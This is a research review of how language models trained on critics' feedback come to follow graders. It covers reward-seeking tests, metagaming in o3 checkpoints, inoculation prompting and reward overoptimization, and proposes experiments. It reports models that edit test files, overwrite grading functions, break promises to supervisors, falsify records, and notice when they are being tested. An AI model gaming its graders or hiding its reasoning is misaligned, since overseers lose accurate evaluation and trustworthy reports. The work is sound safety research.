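A model with a picture of its critic should behave differently after it learns something new about the critic, even without new rewards. According to Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) found this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* when they trained a model on documents about what reward models prefer. The model generalised to behave in line with those preferences.

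Højmark and colleagues, of Apollo Research and OpenAI, built a measurement on the same principle. They test whether a model follows its *grader*, meaning the automated process that scores its outputs, when the grader and someone else want different things:

1. A language model writes thousands of fictional memos, articles and papers. In these, the grader gives higher scores to one style of code, such as building lists in a single expression, while users prefer another, such as building them with a loop. The documents never show an AI system acting on this, so there is no behaviour to copy.
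2. The researchers train one copy of the tested model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. Both copies receive ordinary programming tasks that mention neither preference.

The result is the difference

share of single expressions when the grader likes them − share when the grader likes loops

A large positive number means that the model follows the grader's preference over the other party's. The researchers needed a second party because a test with the grader alone was ambiguous. A model told only that the grader likes single expressions might infer that users like them too, and use them for that reason.

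To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 percentage points when the grader and users disagreed. The method identified the right party in nearly every comparison. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

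These versions show that a model can apply a general aim of pleasing someone to tastes it was never rewarded for, and that the method can detect this. They don't show that ordinary training produces such an aim. The researchers kept only examples in which the model pleased the chosen party, and had it rewrite its reasoning so that pleasing them looked like its own goal. Højmark and colleagues warn that such training probably instils surface patterns rather than deep preferences. The study by Marks and colleagues has a similar limit, because they gave their model documents to teach it about reward models.

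Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, trained two models in a way that is closer to ordinary training. It rewarded them for passing unit tests, and they learned to cheat by editing the test files. Nobody had trained them to follow a grader's taste in style. Yet in the experiment with loops, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original. If the models had learned only a habit of editing test files, the documents about loops should have affected them no more than they affected the originals. The small effect in Kimi K2.5 suggests that how far such training generalises depends heavily on the model.

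Højmark and colleagues also tested four checkpoints (saved stages) from the reinforcement learning that made OpenAI's o3 more capable, all from before any safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader, whether it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. This increase was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others. When two of the grader's opponents conflicted instead, the models' preference between them changed much less over training.

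In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then either keep the promise or break it to finish the task. The documents described what the grader rewarded and stated that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite.

| Checkpoint | Promise broken, grader rewards finishing the task | Promise broken, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
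| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief that the grader rewards finishing the task multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late one. A second test, about falsifying records, showed the same pattern.

This is good evidence that one production run made a model more responsive to what it believed about its grader, but it comes from only that run, and most of the tasks were short. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their recipe many times to get reliable results, so a model that showed no gap might simply have failed to recall the documents.

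The o3 run maximised a reward, so it is only indirect evidence about conditioning on praise. A picture of its critic is more obviously useful to a feedback-conditional policy, because its input includes the critic's words in every training example. In reinforcement learning, the score affects training but usually doesn't appear in the model's input. It is unknown whether this difference affects what a model learns about its critic.

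### Reasoning about graders unprompted

Models also mention graders when nobody else has. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, examines the written reasoning of o3 checkpoints from the same part of training. It uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about scoring or oversight that is outside the task's story. For example, in a scenario about falsifying records, the written reasoning of a late checkpoint included "maybe the dataset's scoring uses LLM to evaluate believability".

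On alignment tests, the model remarked that it might be in such a test in 20.6% of attempts, up from 2%, although this stage of training contained no alignment tasks. The broader kind of reasoning about scoring and oversight became more common both on these tests and on difficult engineering tasks. In the scenario about records, this kind of reasoning increased while the total length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning can't explain that increase.

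Later training, including safety training, had uneven effects. Between the late checkpoint and the released o3, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of attempts in the records scenario. It fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% on an impossible programming task, and it rose from 23.5% to 54.5% in a test where a high score would lead to the model's removal from use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether, where metagaming fell, the model stopped reasoning about graders or only stopped writing that reasoning down. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* likewise suggests that safety training may explain why the released o3 scored lower than its earlier checkpoints. Such reasoning is rare in everyday use. Manual checks confirmed it in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT responses.

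Højmark and colleagues summarise similar findings from another developer, Anthropic. Early training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 generated guesses about what a grader would check. A monitor of the model's internal activity also found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing an internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This is stronger evidence than a remark in the reasoning because it shows that the representation affected what the model did.

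*Models may behave differently in graded episodes* questions whether the published o3 transcripts show metagaming. Even if they do, a model can mention a grader without acting on it. In one of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's scenarios, reasoning about oversight became much more common, but the rate of bad behaviour ended about where it began, and successful cheating during this stretch of training stayed very rare. The experiments that changed the model's beliefs are more convincing because its behaviour changed too.

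A model's picture of its grader can also be wrong. Schoen and Nitishinskaya note that a model may correctly recognise an alignment test but wrongly conclude that the test rewards obeying dangerous instructions. Similarly, a policy asked for "flawless" code might write for a generic reviewer it learned about in pretraining.

### Prompts that explain a bad habit away

The wording of a training prompt can change what a model learns from the same examples. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths questions answered in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used Spanish and capitals for other questions. When the researchers put "You always speak in Spanish" before each training example and removed it after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising,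 so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour.

The method also works on more serious traits. Training a model to write insecure code can make it malicious in unrelated conversations. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced the malicious behavior, although the model still learned to write insecure code.

The prompt has to describe the trait. A similar sentence that did not mention insecure code had no effect. Tan and colleagues also taught a small model that a persona called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob writes in Spanish. Prompts that relied on these associations worked only after the model had learned them. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites earlier work in which prompts that brought out a trait more strongly also protected better against it.

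*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) comes closer to the case of a critic with bad taste. In its experiment, reinforcement learning with a language model as judge rewarded another model for giving dangerous advice. During this training, the system prompt labelled the conversation as being in a quarantine mode, which the model had learned about beforehand. The bad behaviour stayed mostly within that mode, and the method confined it about as well as inoculation prompting did.

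Suppose the training prompt says "please the critic, even if the code doesn't work", and the critic overrates documentation. Broken functions with good documentation fit this prompt, so the model should connect them with pleasing the critic. A user who later asks for code that passes its tests might benefit from what the model learned without getting code that reflects the critic's taste. If the training prompt had called those functions "flawless" instead, the description would have been wrong, and the model might have learned that flawless code doesn't have to work.

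Inoculation's protection depends on removing the prompt, but users usually prompt a feedback-conditional policy with the praise from training. A user who asks the model to please the critic is therefore asking for the behaviour that inoculation attached to those words.

The experiment with Alice and Bob also suggests that "Please the critic" can explain only the tastes the model already associates with the critic. A taste it doesn't know about could still spread to its other work. The prompt should therefore work best for a model with an accurate picture of the critic. Mentioning the critic in every example could also encourage the model to develop such a picture.

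Inoculated traits can also return under other prompts. Tan and colleagues found that "You write insecure code", a sentence that never appeared in training, could still make an inoculated model broadly malicious. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on bad security advice with an educational explanation. A trigger in the prompt then produced misaligned answers up to 29.8% of the time when the advice came from another source, and 0% of the time when the model had written it. This is encouraging because feedback-conditional policies usually train on their own outputs, but training on its own outputs isn't enough to keep a model aligned. Without the educational explanation, the model that had written its own bad advice gave misaligned answers 76.8% of the time even with no trigger.

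*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* tests a method in which a model writes answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then trains on them as if the prompt had permitted it. The method reduced sycophancy and made models less likely to satisfy evaluation criteria at the expense of good answers. In programming tasks, it also made them less likely to write special cases to pass incorrect tests or to overwrite the grading function. Azarbal, who worked on the method, reports that the largest relative reduction in such behaviour came when the final prompt encouraged it.

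That result is more promising for someone who keeps the words "please the critic" in the prompt. They could have the model write functions under the instruction "make the code work, even if the reviewer won't like it" and train it on those functions as answers to "please the reviewer". A later request to please the reviewer might then produce working code more often. This could help only where the first instruction improves the code, so it wouldn't fix functions the model can't write.

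## Experiments that could tell the two apart

To show what a model learned from praise, an experiment needs cases where task success, the critic's tastes and a general idea of praised work lead to different outputs. Moving the coin created such a case in CoinRun. A code experiment could use a problem that is too hard to solve but easy to document, or a reviewer with a preference nobody else shares. The table lists each explanation's predictions for six tests.

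| Test | The model learned the task | It learned this critic's tastes | It uses a general idea of praised work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score outputs with the training critic, an unrelated critic and ground truth | All three scores rise | Mainly the training critic's score rises | Both critics' scores rise more than success does |
| Plant a harmless taste in the critic | The planted feature stays at its usual rate | The feature spreads | The feature stays at its usual rate |
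| Change "correct" to "delighted" in the condition | Success stays the same | The critic's unstated biases remain | The style shifts towards whatever usually delights people |
| Ask for praise from a critic with a false belief | Answers stay true | Answers follow the belief if this critic rewarded it | Answers follow any belief the prompt mentions |
| Strengthen the praise or add rounds | Praise and success rise together | Praise keeps rising while success stalls or falls | Stronger wording has an effect, but extra rounds add little |
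| Probe the model's internal activity | Suppressing a representation of correctness lowers success | Suppressing a representation of this critic removes its tastes from the output | The relevant representation existed before training and works for any critic |

### Scoring the same output three ways

The researcher has the model solve new problems with and without conditioning it on praise. A test suite, the training critic, and a second critic not used in training then score every answer. The main confound is that critics share tastes, so the second critic's scores can rise even if the model solves no more problems.

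The closest existing study is *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning on medical and science questions, each with its own list of grading criteria (a rubric). GPT-4o-mini graded the answers during training, and a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 later graded the same answers against the same criteria. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly credited and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. When GPT-OSS-120B, a more accurate grader, replaced GPT-4o-mini, the share stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science.

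Judges then compared answers without the criteria. In the medical run with the better grader, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the criteria, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the weight in the criteria rewarded an answer for containing something, and little of it penalised errors or padding. An unrelated critic therefore needs its own instructions, because a different model given the same ones can miss the same faults.

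Even critics of very different quality can make similar mistakes. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as GPT-OSS-120B, but the two models' mistakes were of the same kinds, in nearly the same proportions. For example, both credited answers that met only half of a two-part criterion. Agreement between critics is therefore weaker evidence than the results of a test suite, so the experiment should use problems that have test suites.

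### Planting a taste

If researchers plant a taste in the critic, they know what to look for in the model, as in the hidden-objectives audit. They make the critic favour a feature that doesn't affect success, train the model on the critic's verdicts, and count how often the feature appears when the model is conditioned on praise. The feature should be unrelated to quality in ordinary text, because otherwise the model's general idea of praised work could also produce it.

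Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted four tastes in a language-model judge: certain words, blessings, self-praise and a particular output format. Their reward was the judge's ordinary score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected the planted feature. They recorded the two parts separately, so they could see when the model began to pursue the bonus to the detriment of the ordinary score. They trained Qwen3-4B on two sets of tasks with each taste, and it exploited the taste in six of the eight settings.

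The table compares the start of exploitation with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps. The ratio is the odds that a successful answer had the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one did, so a value below 1 means the feature was more common in unsuccessful answers.

| Tasks | Planted taste | Odds ratio | Exploitation began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
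| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Following instructions | Output format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health questions | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health questions | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Following instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |

The model generally found the judge's taste sooner when the favored feature accompanied success. Exploiting that taste could also hurt performance: on a health benchmark, training with the ordinary judge raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a judge that favored self-praise lowered it to 36.1. The researchers suspect that in the two settings without exploitation, the model almost never produced the feature by chance. A planted taste must therefore be for something the reference policy already does fairly often, or the feature's absence after training means little.

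The main confound is that a feature can spread even if the critic has no taste for it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. When a training step changes the probabilities of outputs, the average level of a trait changes by the covariance between the trait and the factor that multiplies each output's probability. For conditioning on praise, this extends Shapira and colleagues' result about agreement to any feature. A feature becomes more common if outputs that have it earn praise more often than outputs that don't, and a feature that merely tends to accompany correct work meets this condition.

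Soubki and colleagues tested this with arithmetic questions that had four possible answers. Each prompt included a suggestion from another person, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct, not on whether it agreed with the suggestion. They varied how often the suggestion was right, trained a small model three times at each level, and then tested each trained model with only wrong suggestions. When the suggestions had been right 10% or 25% of the time in training, they had almost no influence on the models' answers. But one of the three models trained with 50% accuracy followed nearly every wrong suggestion, as did two of three at 75% and two of three at 90%. A model trained without suggestions answered 99% of the questions correctly, so the arithmetic was learnable.

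Avoiding this confound requires the planted feature to be equally common in correct and incorrect work. *RATE* (2024), a method for measuring what reward models respond to, shows a simple way to do this. It sorts examples into the four combinations of a wanted and an unwanted attribute, then sets the correlation between the two by choosing how many examples to sample from each group. One of its datasets has 2,287 examples in every group. Paired prompts also help at test time. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) asks each question with and without a cue to measure how strongly the cue affects an agent's choice of tool.

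A poorly chosen feature can make the result hard to interpret. In *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the preferred answer began with "Yes, you are right." 80% of the time and the rejected answer 20% of the time. After reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model, for 92.67% of test prompts, all 50 sampled answers contained the phrase. A reward model trained to ignore the phrase reduced this to 19.78%. But the user's suggestion was correct in every prompt, so the phrase was true, and an earlier stage of training had already taught it to the model. The experiment shows that a planted phrase can appear in most of a model's answers, but not whether the model would tell a user who is wrong that they are right.

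### From "correct" to "delighted"

A researcher can train one model and compare its answers to the same problems when it is conditioned on "correct, clear and concise", which names particular qualities, and on "The reviewer was delighted", which specifies only a pleased reviewer. If the answers are short only when the condition includes "concise", brevity was a stated taste. If reassuring comments appear under both conditions, they probably reflect an unstated bias, since neither condition mentions reassurance.

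A drop in success under "delighted" is harder to interpret, because the critic may have used "correct" and "delighted" for different work. If 90% of the functions it called "correct" worked, but only 70% of those it praised with "delighted" did, even a perfectly trained model should write fewer working functions when conditioned on "delighted".

Randomising the words removes this confound. Before training, the researcher flips a coin for each praising critique to decide whether it says "correct" or "delighted". The two words then accompany the same mix of functions, so a model that relied only on its training pairs would respond to both in the same way. Any difference comes from what the model had already learned about the words. The test is therefore a good measure of the general idea of praised work.

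Luo and colleagues came close to running this test when they compared casual comments with careful reviews, but they changed the style in training as well as at test time. Even their casual praise mentioned qualities, as in "concise and easy to follow", so their comparison can't separate stated tastes from unstated ones.

### Praise from a critic who is wrong

Suppose one reviewer believes that Python's built-in sorting is unreliable and marks down any function that uses it, while another has no such belief. The researcher trains the model on critiques that name their reviewer, then asks for a function that the first reviewer would call flawless and, separately, one that the second would. If the model learned the task, it uses the built-in sort for both reviewers, but if it learned its critics' tastes, it avoids the built-in sort for the first reviewer only.

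The main confound is that the model may just be obeying the user. A user who asks for work that will please a particular reviewer may want the model to respect that reviewer's views, even if they are mistaken. The researcher should therefore also ask for "a function that passes every test" and mention the reviewer only in passing. If the model still avoids the built-in sort, the user's request doesn't explain why. The researcher should also ask about sorting in a neutral prompt, to check that the model knows the truth about the built-in sort.

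No study has done this with praise as the condition, but several have tested whether models go along with a user's false belief. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) found that Flan-PaLM-8B, a model trained to follow instructions, repeated users' opinions 26.0% more often than the model it came from, on questions with no correct answer. In another test, users endorsed clearly wrong sums, and sufficiently large models stopped agreeing after training on examples in which a statement's truth was unrelated to the user's opinion. Reward models can also give agreement higher scores, and Shapira and colleagues found that they did so slightly more often when the user applied more pressure, for example by asking "Are you sure?"

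Soubki and colleagues' measure of influence suits this test. They counted how often the model chose a wrong answer when the other person suggested it, and subtracted how often it chose the same answer when the person suggested a different wrong one. This removes mistakes the model would have made anyway. The sorting experiment could do the same with two reviewers who hold different false beliefs.

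### More praise and more rounds

The next test increases the selection pressure by asking for rarer praise or adding rounds of bootstrapping, and plots the critic's score against true success. If success peaks while the critic's score keeps rising, the model is exploiting the critic.

The standard curves come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as ground truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels. They then optimised a policy against a small model and measured the result with the large one, calling that measurement the gold score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the results:

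choosing the best of n answers: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the initial improvement and β the later decline. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. For example, if the gold score peaked when the policy chose the best of 32 answers, it would fall back to its starting level when the policy chose the best of about 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

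Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but peaked at almost the same KL divergence. For a similar gain, reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy than choosing the best of n samples did, so an experiment comparing conditioning with reinforcement learning should plot success against the critic's score rather than KL divergence.

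*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, with quality measured by GPT-4's comparisons. Those methods have no separate reward model either, so lacking one doesn't by itself protect a feedback-conditional policy from overoptimization.

A recent successor, *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), used written criteria and current judges. It trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same answers every 20 steps. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. Hiding a random half of the criteria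 at each step made the reward harder to exploit and raised the average science score over the last 200 steps from 50.4% to 57.4%, with little change in the peak.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) measured true accuracy in a model trained for legal reasoning. Of 320 test questions, the model went from right to wrong on 141 during training and from wrong to right on only 4. Its answers grew by an average of 86 words and contained more citations and legal jargon. On a smaller set of 84 questions, accuracy had already dropped from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45, less than a tenth of the way through training.

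These curves need not have the same shape. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), success can also rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on how the critic's errors relate to the outputs that optimisation favours. A critic that overrates every output by the same amount still ranks them correctly and does no harm. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the critic's accuracy among the best outputs is what matters. The researcher should therefore recheck the critic against ground truth in every round, because a critic can become misleading without changing, as the reviewer did after one round in the four-type example.

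Success can also stop improving even if the model isn't exploiting the critic. *No More Stale Feedback* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that a frozen critic's advice became less useful as the policy improved and made subtler mistakes. Training can also damage a model in ways unrelated to the critic. A parallel run that replaces the critic's verdicts with a test suite's helps rule this out, because success should fall there only if the training itself is at fault. Extra rounds are also a safer way to raise the pressure than extravagant praise, which the model may never have seen and which could lower success for that reason alone.

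### Looking inside the model

The last experiment tests whether the model represents correctness, the critic's approval or both, and which of them affects its output. A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts such a property from the model's internal activity. If correct work almost always earned praise in the probe's training data, the probe can't distinguish the two properties. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) avoids a similar problem by varying the correctness of a user's claim independently of whether the response praises the user. For code, the probe's training data would need both working and broken functions, with some of each praised by the reviewer and some criticised.

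Probes can also become inaccurate during training. Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 internal features while a model learned school mathematics. Features that initially accompanied correct answers generally became more active, but their activity levelled off after three to five steps while accuracy kept improving. The researchers froze the part of the network they measured so that each feature would keep its meaning. In ordinary training, a model may start to represent the same concept differently, which would make a fixed probe inaccurate. Researchers can refit the probe at each stage, but this requires fresh examples with known answers.

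A probe shows only that information is present. A model that has read thousands of reviews may represent the critic's opinion without using it to write code. To test whether the model uses it, the researcher suppresses the representation and checks how the output changes. If the planted taste disappears and the model's success at the task doesn't change, the model was using its representation of the critic to produce the taste. But suppression can disrupt neighbouring representations too, so the researcher should also suppress some unrelated ones for comparison.

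### A complete experiment

Luo and colleagues' recipe can combine several of these tests. A 7-billion-parameter model writes several Python functions for each task, a hidden test suite checks them, and the researcher keeps one working and one broken function per task. A script then plants a feature by naming the returned variable either `ans` or `res`. The name doesn't affect how the function runs, and the script can give it any correlation with correctness.

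The critic is a program with known praise rates. The neutral version praises 75% of working functions and 25% of broken ones. In the biased version, both rates are 15 points higher for functions that use `ans` and 15 points lower for those that use `res`. A language model puts the verdicts into words, choosing "correct" or "delighted" at random for praise. A tenth of the examples have a blank critique, much as Luo and colleagues suggest for neutral feedback, to provide a baseline without praise.

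The experiment has six arms. The last two columns show what the Bayes formula predicts when someone asks for praise, with both columns starting from 50%.

| Arm | Critic | `ans` in working / broken functions | Ideal accuracy | Ideal share of `ans` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Neutral | 50% / 50% | 75% | 50% |
| Taste alone | Biased | 50% / 50% | 75% | 65% |
| Taste aligned with success | Biased | 80% / 20% | 84% | 80% |
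| Taste opposed to success | Biased | 20% / 80% | 66% | 50% |
| Correlation alone | Neutral | 80% / 20% | 75% | 65% |
| Shuffled verdicts | Random | 50% / 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the correlation-alone arm, `ans` spreads exactly as much as in the taste-alone arm, even though the critic ignores the variable's name. A researcher who found `ans` 65% of the time without controlling the correlation could not tell whether the correlation or the critic's taste had caused it. In the opposed arm, the two influences cancel out, which hides the taste. Real models will fall short of the ideal accuracy because they can't predict with certainty whether the function they are writing will pass, but they can always choose the variable's name.

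Each trained model then writes functions for new tasks, conditioned in turn on praise, criticism and a blank. The researcher records the test results, the variable names and the verdicts of the training critic and an unrelated language model. The biased arms continue for three rounds of bootstrapping. Under the formula, use of `ans` in the taste-alone arm would rise from 65% after one round to 79% after three.

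The following outcomes would support each explanation:

- **The task.** Praise raises accuracy in the control and taste-alone arms by at least 5 points more than in the shuffled arm, and `ans` is no more common in the taste-alone arm than in the control.
- **The critic's tastes.** `ans` is at least 5 points more common in the taste-alone arm than in the control, and the effect reverses when the critic favours `res`. Accuracy is no better than in the shuffled arm.
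- **A general idea of praised work.** Praise raises accuracy as much in the shuffled arm as in the others, the two wordings of praise produce different styles, and `ans` doesn't spread.

A model trained on shuffled verdicts might also learn to ignore praise altogether, so the untrained model, prompted for flawless code, is a useful second comparison for the general idea.

To detect a difference of d between two arms with 80% power at the 5% significance level, each arm needs about 16 × p(1 − p) / d² test tasks, where p is the success rate. If the control arm solves 70%, detecting a 5-point change takes 16 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.05² ≈ 1,340 tasks per arm. Using the same tasks in both arms reduces this number, to about 630 if the results differ on 20% of tasks. Detecting the taste's ideal effect of 15 points would take only about 180.

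More tasks can't compensate for too few training runs. Soubki and colleagues ran the same training settings three times, and only one run produced a model that followed nearly every wrong suggestion. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, then with six runs per arm, this variation alone gives the difference between two arms a standard error of 1.7 points, so a 5-point effect would be visible. In three of the six runs with a biased critic, the critic should favor the name `ans`, and in the other three it should favor `res`, so that any existing association with either name cancels out.

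### How much of the praise comes from success

Mixed results are likely, because a perfectly trained model in the taste-alone arm would learn both the task and the taste. The balance between the two also varies with difficulty, so the researcher should split the results by how often the untrained model solves each task.

The researcher can also report what share of the gain in praise comes from success:

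gain from success = change in accuracy × (praise rate of working functions − praise rate of broken ones)

The critic's praise rates for working and broken functions change during training, so the formula uses the average of the gap between them before and after. In the taste-alone arm, ideal conditioning raises accuracy from 50% to 75% and the critic's overall praise rate from 50% to 67%. The gap narrows from 50 points to 44, an average of 47. Higher accuracy therefore accounts for 0.25 × 47 = 11.75 of the 17-point rise in praise, or 69%. The other 31% comes from functions earning more praise without being more likely to work.

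Some of that remainder could come from real improvements that the tests don't measure, such as readable code, rather than from the critic's tastes. With a planted taste, the researcher can check by renaming every returned variable to `res` and asking the critic again. The gain then falls from 17 points to 12.5, which attributes 74% of it to success. The two methods divide the overlap between success and taste differently, so researchers should say which one they used and give a margin of error. The share attributed to success can also be negative, as it would be for a model like the one in *Better Call Reward* if its critic still preferred correct answers. When the total gain is close to zero, the share is too unstable to report.

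### Work without an answer key

Planting a preference in the critic works even for writing that no test suite can check, such as short stories and condolence letters. Suppose a critic secretly favours stories that mention a lighthouse. If the model mentions lighthouses more often when conditioned on praise, it has learned something about that critic, not just about good stories. This test shows whether training transmits the critic's arbitrary preferences, but not how much the stories improved.

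A stronger judge can stand in for ground truth if researchers interpret its scores carefully. Yang and colleagues look at whether each judge's scores rise or fall and ignore the size of the gap between them. A fixed bias would shift all of a judge's scores equally, so it couldn't make them fall while the other judge's scores rise. The stronger judge's errors could still change as the outputs change, so Yang and colleagues also examined which criteria the weaker judge had wrongly credited.

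Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs no outside judge. The model writes answers with the grading criteria in view, and the researcher compares the probabilities it assigns to those answers with and without the criteria. The difference shrinks as the model learns to write that way unprompted. In their four main runs, this measure correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training judge's score was highest at or near the end of every run, even when the panel's score had already peaked. Researchers can use the measure to help decide when to stop training, but not to find out what the criteria leave out.

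Comparing early and late outputs can also expose tastes that nobody planted or suspected. Wang, Hao and colleagues gave an AI agent the training logs without telling it which taste they had planted. The agent compared outputs from different stages and located the start of exploitation to within 20 steps on average across six runs. Monitors that examined each step separately missed it in three of them. Each run had only one planted taste, while a real critic has many, so people would still have to decide which changes in the writing are improvements.
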